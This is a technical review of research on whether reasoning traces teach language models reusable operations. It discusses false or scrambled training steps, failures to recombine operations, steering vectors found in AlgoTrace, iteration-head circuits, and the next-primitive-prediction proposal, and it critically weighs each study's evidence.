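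The scrambled traces show that the steps don't have to be readable. None of the traces from these models passed the checker, yet light scrambling had almost no effect on accuracy. The scrambled text still contains the right names and values, so the model can look up earlier results in it. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) similarly found that models did about as well when the researchers kept only the numbers and symbols in the traces.

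The model still wrote some invalid traces when it was trained only on true ones. The share of its correct answers that came with an invalid trace rose from 0.5 percent at 15 operations to 31.6 percent at 23 operations. In about half of those traces, every calculation was correct but the model used the wrong quantities or named one that wasn't in the problem. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Qwen3 1.7B showed the opposite mismatch, writing a correct trace and then a wrong answer in 4 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

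Puduppully and colleagues also looked for signs that their model had learned whole routines. In training, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain. For this test, they kept the text of the problems but asked for a different quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 percent, and in a version with more irrelevant information it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 percent. Most of the extra steps led toward the quantity in the original question. The model had partly learned to work toward the last quantity in the chain, but it usually still produced only the steps it needed.

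### False steps in pretrained models

Small models trained from scratch may not represent large pretrained ones, so Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen3 8B. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the searches written out in ordinary language.

| Traces | Loop-free mazes | Long corridors | Random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
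| True | 100.0 | 99.3 | 6.0 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 0.7 | 38.1 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but they appear to show the opposite. True traces beat swapped traces on every type of maze, including a fifth type not in the table, and answer-only training beat swapped traces on four of the five. On long corridors, true traces produced a 21-point gain that swapped traces did not.

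In mathematics, pretrained models can tolerate many false details in the solutions they are trained on. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on 4,618 long solutions from another model and on versions of them altered in various ways. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Accuracy |
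|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |

Making every digit random nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that the structure of a solution matters and the content of each step has little effect. Solutions with wrong final answers may also contain many sound steps. Still, the shuffled solutions contained the same steps as the correct ones and brought no gain, so the model must have learned something from how each step follows from the last. *Shape of Thought* (2025) offers another reason why imperfect solutions can help. It found that model-written solutions, even those with wrong answers, can be better training data than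 human-written ones, partly because they are closer to what the trained model would write itself.

Errors do more harm to a smaller model, but reinforcement learning can repair the damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K solutions, carried each mistake through the rest of the working, and fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on the results. As the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100 percent, the average share of test problems the model solved within two attempts fell from 43.6 to 13.8 percent. The average includes training sets with wrong final answers. False steps followed by the right answer did the least damage. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, all the models solved about 60 percent.

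The researchers also fine-tuned the model on only eight short examples of false addition, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After training with outcome reward, it solved 69.3 percent of the problems, compared with 60.7 percent for the model that began with thousands of correct solutions and 35.0 percent for one trained only with reward. The false sums can't have taught it arithmetic, so they most likely helped by showing it how to lay out a solution. Layout is especially important here because an answer counts only if it appears in a set format. The model trained only with reward solved 80.1 percent of the problems when given 32 attempts, so it could already do most of them.

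As in the two-hop experiments, false steps seem to do little harm when a model already has the skill, and much more when it is learning the facts or the procedure from the traces. Neither mathematics experiment held out combinations of skills, so a model could do well in both without learning any new operation from the traces.

### True steps that don't recombine

True traces can also fail to produce reusable skills. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. Most problems apply two operations, and the trace gives the string after the first.

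The models solved every problem that used a pair of operations they had seen in training. When they trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got the whole solution right 0.01 percent of the time. Models trained on two-step problems also failed on problems with one or three steps, and models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters.

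Large pretrained models did little better after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Llama 3 8B solved 8.5 percent of problems with a new pair, and Qwen3 14B solved 0.01 percent. Neither solved more than 0.3 percent of problems with a new number of steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

They support this with a bound on the expected loss in the test:

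R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The term Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. When the test uses only pairs that are absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The bound then allows any result from a perfect score to complete failure, so the argument depends on the experiments.

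The experiments used very few combinations. Suppose the held-out problem is to move the first letter to the end twice. In training, whenever that operation came first, the alphabet shift came second. A model could therefore fit every example by learning to shift the alphabet after moving the first letter. The results are consistent with this rule, since the models always wrote the correct intermediate string and then almost always gave the wrong answer. The parity models that Abedsoltan and colleagues trained on 122 tasks did recombine their steps, perhaps because a rule like this is less likely to fit so many tasks.

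The models quickly learned the missing kind of problem when it made up only about 0.015 percent of the data in further training. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution. But the same result would also be expected if the models already had both operations and lacked only examples of using the same operation twice in a row. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could teach a model one missing pair of operations and test it on another, which would require more than two operations and many more pairs in training.

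## Reusable operations inside models, and the proposal to predict the next primitive

The strongest evidence of a reusable operation is a component inside the network that does the same job in different tasks. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in pretrained language models that seemed to correspond to single operations, and added those patterns while a model was working on something else. Ida Momennejad, a co-author, later used the study to support next primitive prediction, a proposal to train models on such operations directly.

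### Finding an operation and switching it on

Most of the experiments use Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, and the traveling salesperson problem. The model is given the distances between cities and must find the shortest route that visits each one and returns to the start. Many solutions begin with the nearest-neighbor rule, which means always going to the closest unvisited city.

Lippl and colleagues first ran Phi-4 on written solutions and recorded its activity for every token at layer 17 of 40. They then sorted the records into 50 clusters with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points.

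They then labeled the clusters by reading the text around each cluster's tokens. One cluster was active where the solution chose the closest remaining city, and another was active just before the solution added up the length of a route. Another language model, GPT-4o, produced similar labels from samples of the text. The tokens alone don't always show what a cluster does. For example, one cluster appeared mainly on the total length of a route, but a comparison or check usually followed, so the researchers guessed that its activity prompts checking.

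Next they turned each cluster into a vector, v, by averaging the output of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens. They chose these heads because they matter most when the model picks up simple tasks from examples, such as giving a word's opposite. Finally, they added the vector to the activity h at one layer while the model wrote a new solution:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength. The table shows how much each vector changed the behavior it was meant to produce, as a percentage of the unmodified model's value. The "best setting" column uses whichever layer and strength gave the largest effect, so it overstates what a typical setting would do. The last column uses layer 17 and a strength of 1.25 throughout. A negative change in position means the behavior came earlier.

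| Operation | Behavior measured | Best setting | Same setting for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | Share of routes that follow the rule | +56.1 | +0.7 |
| Generate a route | Number of different valid routes | +143.9 | +58.4 |
| Compute a distance | Position of the first distance calculation | −86.5 | −85.9 |
| Give the final answer | Position of the final answer | −81.5 | −60.5 |
| Compare or verify, first cluster | Words about comparing | +1,103.7 | +30.5 |
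| Compare or verify, second cluster | Words about verifying | +706.5 | −26.1 |

At the best settings, every behavior responded most to a vector with a matching label. At the common setting, the nearest-neighbor vector had almost no effect, and no vector increased the number of words about verifying. Lippl and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbor vector works better at slightly earlier layers.

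To check whether each vector only makes certain words more likely, the researchers also added it just before the model's output, where it can affect only the choice of words, and subtracted that effect from its effect in the middle layers. For the nearest-neighbor vector, 33.2 of the 56.1 points remained, so it does more than make certain words more likely.

Triggering an operation also doesn't ensure that the model fits it into a solution. When Lippl and colleagues used the setting that best produced each vector's own behavior, four of the six vectors reduced the number of different valid routes by at least 95 percent. Pushing the model strongly toward one operation seems to keep it from using the others.

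### Moving and adding operations

To test transfer, Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors from solutions to AIME competition problems and added them to Phi-4 while it looked for routes. The vectors had labels such as "solve equation", "verification" and "spatial reasoning". All four vectors they tested made the model generate more routes and raised the share of nearest-neighbor routes by 2.8 to 6.2 percent.

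These effects were statistically significant, but they don't match the labels. Solving equations has no obvious connection to producing nearest-neighbor routes. Both changes are typical of Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 fine-tuned for reasoning, so the vectors may have pushed Phi-4 toward a general style of working rather than transferring one operation from mathematics.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The researchers extracted one vector from a task of naming the first point on a path and another from a task of naming the last point. They added each vector just after Phi-4 had written a route partway through a solution. The first-point vector made the model mention the route's first city more often, and the last-point vector made it mention the last city more often. Neither vector had a detectable effect on mentions of the other city.

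Lippl and colleagues also tested whether two operations can be combined by adding their vectors. In one problem, the paths are B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V. The rewards are 65 for A and 15 for V, while Y, which is on neither path, has rewards of 75 and 45. The model has to name the endpoint with the highest reward, which is A. Llama 3 8B could solve such problems when given examples but not without them. Adding a vector for finding endpoints and a vector for comparing rewards made it almost as accurate without examples as it was with them. The same method gave mixed results in other models, including versions of Phi-4 and Qwen.

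Even when Llama succeeded, one operation may not have used the other's result. The model could have combined a preference for endpoints with a preference for high rewards and chosen the letter that scored best overall. Problems in which the second step needs the first step's answer would be a harder test. When Chen and colleagues combined two adapters that stored separate facts, models rarely chained the facts.

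These experiments also don't show that training on steps created the operations. Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions contained more verification and planning than Phi-4's, which often tried every route or guessed. Lippl and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for reasoning strengthens the composition of primitives. But Phi-4-Reasoning's additional training differed in both data and objective, and the study has no version trained on the same problems with answers alone. The clusters for both models also came from Phi-4's activity as it processed their solutions, so the comparison is mainly about what the two models wrote and is weaker evidence of how they work internally.

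### A loop that several tasks share

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, had more control over training, because they taught small transformers from scratch. In their tasks, the model reads a list x₁, x₂, … and writes a running state after each element:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

For parity, each state is the parity of the bits so far, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

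To write the third state, the model has to find the third bit. The four bits are at positions 1 to 4, an end marker is at position 5, and the first two states are at positions 6 and 7. The first layer's attention locates the marker. The model then subtracts the marker's position from the current one and adds 1 to get the bit's position, 7 − 5 + 1 = 3. The second layer's attention retrieves that bit, and a small network in the same layer combines it with the latest state. Both are 1, so the new state is 0.

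Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. Only its last calculation depends on F, so the rest can work for any task with the same loop. When the researchers blocked either layer from attending to its target, accuracy fell to near chance. They also trained a model to copy bits, then retrained only the small network in its second layer on parity. The model reached perfect accuracy within 20 passes through the data.

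The loop also sped up learning on a new task when training could change the whole network. Cabannes and colleagues first trained models for 200 passes on a task in arithmetic modulo 11, where each step multiplies the state by the next number and adds 1. These models then learned parity in fewer than 30 further passes, while models trained only on parity needed about 1,000.

This is unusually direct evidence that step prediction can create a reusable component. The circuit reads the latest state from the text, as the two-hop models did in their second stage, so a model that never writes its states could not use it. It is also the kind of shared looping pattern that Xiao and colleagues said the Neural Programmer-Interpreter had to learn separately for each program. The transfer is narrow, though, because all the tasks use the same loop and format.

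A model can also write correct steps without having formed this circuit. Some small models stored each bit together with the one before it, then attended only to every second position. A one-layer transformer, which has too few layers for an iteration head, still learned to write correct parity traces.

### Operations as the training target

In these experiments, reusable operations emerged from predicting tokens. In June 2026, Momennejad and Raileanu proposed training models to predict the operations themselves. Their framework has a finite set of primitives, P. Some primitives represent things, such as objects and states, and others are operations, such as comparing or retrieving. A second set, C, contains composition operators, such as sequencing, branching and recursion, which determine how primitives combine.

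A small set can generate an unlimited number of solutions if at least one operator can apply repeatedly, much as adding 1 again and again generates all the natural numbers from zero. Each solution is a path through a primitive transition graph, whose nodes are the primitives it uses and whose edges are the operators that connect them. Next primitive prediction trains a model to choose the next node and edge:

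L = −log P(pₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁ | p₁:ₜ, c₁:ₜ, W)

Here p₁:ₜ and c₁:ₜ are the primitives and operators so far, and W describes the current "world", the rules and constraints of the setting. In the string task from the beginning, the model would have to predict "reverse" and "sequencing" after "double", whereas ordinary step prediction trained it to write the result, "aabbcc". The loss resembles that of the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, but that network also had to predict each call's arguments, which this formula omits.

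The formula does not favor reuse. If a library contained a separate primitive for each of 10,000 tasks, a model could reach zero loss by predicting the right one every time. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore add a pressure toward the smallest set of primitives that can reconstruct all the successful traces. This is a form of minimum description length, the principle of choosing the description of the data that takes the least space to write down, including any definitions it needs.

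Specifying a solution as four steps, each chosen from a library of ten primitives, takes 4 × log₂ 10 ≈ 13.3 bits. Choosing a single primitive from a library of 10,000 special-purpose ones takes the same number of bits, log₂ 10,000, but that library needs 10,000 definitions instead of ten.

The researchers suggest approximating this pressure during training by penalizing a model whenever it uses a special-purpose operation that existing primitives could replace, but they give no formula for the penalty. Sequences that recur often, such as "compute a distance, check it against a threshold, then branch", can become new primitives. The pressure has to balance the shorter solutions this allows against the larger library it creates.

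### Measuring reuse

Momennejad and Raileanu also propose several measures of whether a model has learned reusable primitives. The Primitive Reuse Index counts how often each primitive appears in different families of tasks. Compositional Depth Generalization is the success rate on solutions deeper than any in training, so it is close to length generalization. Transfer-as-Recomposition tests a fixed library of primitives in new settings or on tasks that require new combinations, so it covers both transfer and recombination. Two other measures track how much new primitives help and how well performance holds up when the mix of tasks changes.

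The reuse index could be misleading by itself. When Lippl and colleagues labeled 46 clusters from route-finding solutions, eight reflected punctuation, labels and other features of the writing. A cluster for commas might appear in every family of tasks and score very highly. Momennejad and Raileanu's causal tests, which remove a component or insert it elsewhere, would help rule out such cases.

The researchers rely on these measures to distinguish their proposal from earlier work. In reinforcement learning, an option is a reusable skill defined by where it can start, how to act and when to stop. Options are usually tied to the environment in which the system learned them, and the set need not be small. DreamCoder, a program-writing system from 2021, is more similar to the proposal. It compresses successful programs into a library of shared functions and, like the proposal, favors a small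 library.

Momennejad and Raileanu say they want a different kind of generalization from DreamCoder's. They ask whether a primitive from one family of tasks reappears, in the same role, in an unrelated family, whereas researchers in library learning ask whether shared functions shorten programs for the same task.

That difference is more in evaluation than in training. Training favors a small library in both cases, so DreamCoder might find equally general functions if it learned from equally varied tasks. As evidence that primitives can transfer between task families, the proposal describes an experiment that moved an operation from route-finding to AIME problems. *AlgoTrace* reports transfer in the other direction, from AIME to route-finding, and the effects didn't match the labels.

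### Would the objective produce reuse?

Momennejad and Raileanu report no experiment that trains a model this way. They propose that if training enforces a constraint that favors reusing a minimal set of primitives, minimizing the loss pushes the model toward solutions built from a shared set, and these primitives can be recombined across families of tasks.

The first conclusion mostly restates the assumption, and a small set of primitives isn't enough to support the second. A model can use few primitives and still tie each one to a particular context, as the parity models tied a bit to particular steps.

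Having the right primitives may not be enough either. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small language models that performed every primitive reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning until they had some supervised practice at combining primitives. Next primitive prediction would provide such practice, since its traces contain whole solutions. But ordinary step prediction on composed tasks provides it too, so attributing any gain to the new objective would require comparing the two.

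One practical objection is that the method may be hard to train. Momennejad and Raileanu reply that pretrained models already contain directions that steer particular operations, so training could start from such a model. They add that networks trained on many tasks develop specialized parts without anyone designing them. They say it is an open question whether the method would cost more or less than next-token training. Their reply makes the proposal seem more feasible but also weakens the case for it, because it implies that existing training methods already produce some of the structure the new objective is supposed to create.

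Another objection is that scale will be enough. Momennejad and Raileanu cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that more computation and data work better than building structure into a system, and the hypothesis that maximizing reward is sufficient for intelligence. They answer that scale and reward improve performance but don't by themselves make models interpretable or able to learn from little data. They argue that systems need both qualities to adapt safely to unfamiliar settings.

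This answer leaves open whether scale could also produce recombination, as it did on tasks like SCAN. A sequence of named operations would be easier to inspect than a network's activity, but only if the names describe what the network actually computes. Researchers could directly test the claim about learning from less data by training the same network on the same traces with three objectives: next-token prediction, next-primitive prediction, and next-primitive prediction with the pressure toward a small library. Testing each version on held-out combinations would show what each change added.

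### Where the primitives come from

Someone has to supply or discover the primitives before any such training. One approach is to extract them from expert solutions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (October 2026) does this for retail customer service, telecom troubleshooting and searching for software tools. A strong model, Kimi-K3, solved artificial practice tasks in each area. The researchers cut the model's traces into 3,141 segments and grouped them into 35 clusters.

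The clusters showed only where operations recurred, so another model, Claude 5 Opus, decided what the operations were and wrote 37 primitives. Each primitive pairs an instruction to a small model, whose weights stay fixed, with a program that checks the model's output. Fifteen of the 37 were useful in more than one area. A search then assembled the primitives and a set of rules into a program, starting from a version the researchers wrote by hand. This program either writes a model's reasoning for it or checks the model's actions.

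The table compares this program with fine-tuning on the same expert traces. It shows the average percentage of test tasks that three Nemotron models completed.

| Method | Retail | Telecom | Tool search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 73.1 | 45.3 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the traces | 78.4 | 49.4 | 48.1 |
| Program built from the traces | 81.9 | 93.7 | 50.2 |

The program also raised the telecom score of Granite-4.2-8B, a smaller model, from 43.0 to 91.2 percent. Explicit operations can therefore work far better than imitating the same traces, at least for troubleshooting. The advantage was small in the other two areas, and the program used about five to ten times as much computation per task as the model alone.

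The primitives account for only part of the gain. With one of the Nemotron models, the handwritten starting program raised the telecom score from 47.4 to 68.4 percent. When another language model revised that program without the traces or the primitives, the score reached 75.4 percent, compared with 94.4 percent for the full method. The remaining 19 points could come from the primitives, from the rules taken from the traces, or from using expert actions to guide the search. The researchers don't claim that their method recovers primitives automatically or that these primitives transfer to other areas.

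A model can also invent its own primitives from inputs and outputs alone, as *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* showed in April 2026. An encoder looks at several examples of a task and writes a short program in a vocabulary of 512 tokens that initially mean nothing. A second network executes the program one token at a time. Training rewards correct outputs on an example the encoder hasn't seen, and discourages the use of many different tokens by adding a small multiple of

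Σₖ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢₖ)]

where pᵢₖ is the probability of token k at place i, counting every place in a batch of programs. The product is the chance that token k never appears, so the sum is roughly the number of different tokens in use. This is a concrete version of the pressure that Momennejad and Raileanu want.

When trained to shift lists left by one to five places, the model learned to use token 231 for a shift of one and token 476 for a shift of two. It wrote a shift of four as 231, 476, 231. For a shift of eight, which it had never seen, it used four copies of token 231 and two of token 476. It was 99 percent accurate on shifts of six to ten places. A model trained only on shifts of seven to nine places solved every shift of one to three, so it had learned units smaller than any shift in its training.

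The model also recombined operations. After training on single functions, such as reversing a list, it solved 91 percent of tasks that needed two or more functions, but only with a search that adjusted the encoder's program to fit the examples, starting from 8,192 different points. Without the search, it solved 17 percent. The encoder had therefore not learned to combine the functions itself, but its vocabulary allowed the search to find the right combinations.

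Removing the penalty on using many different tokens lowered accuracy only slightly overall. The penalty helped when the test required shorter programs than training did, and made no difference when it required longer ones. Accuracy on new kinds of tasks fell from 97 percent to 5 percent or less when the researchers removed the step-by-step execution, or let either network use continuous values instead of distinct tokens. In this model, reuse came mainly from an architecture that had to build every program from separate tokens, and the penalty contributed little.

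The tasks were also simpler than those Momennejad and Raileanu have in mind. Each token stood for one fixed operation, so the model couldn't learn a general "add k" that works for any k, and the programs had no branches.
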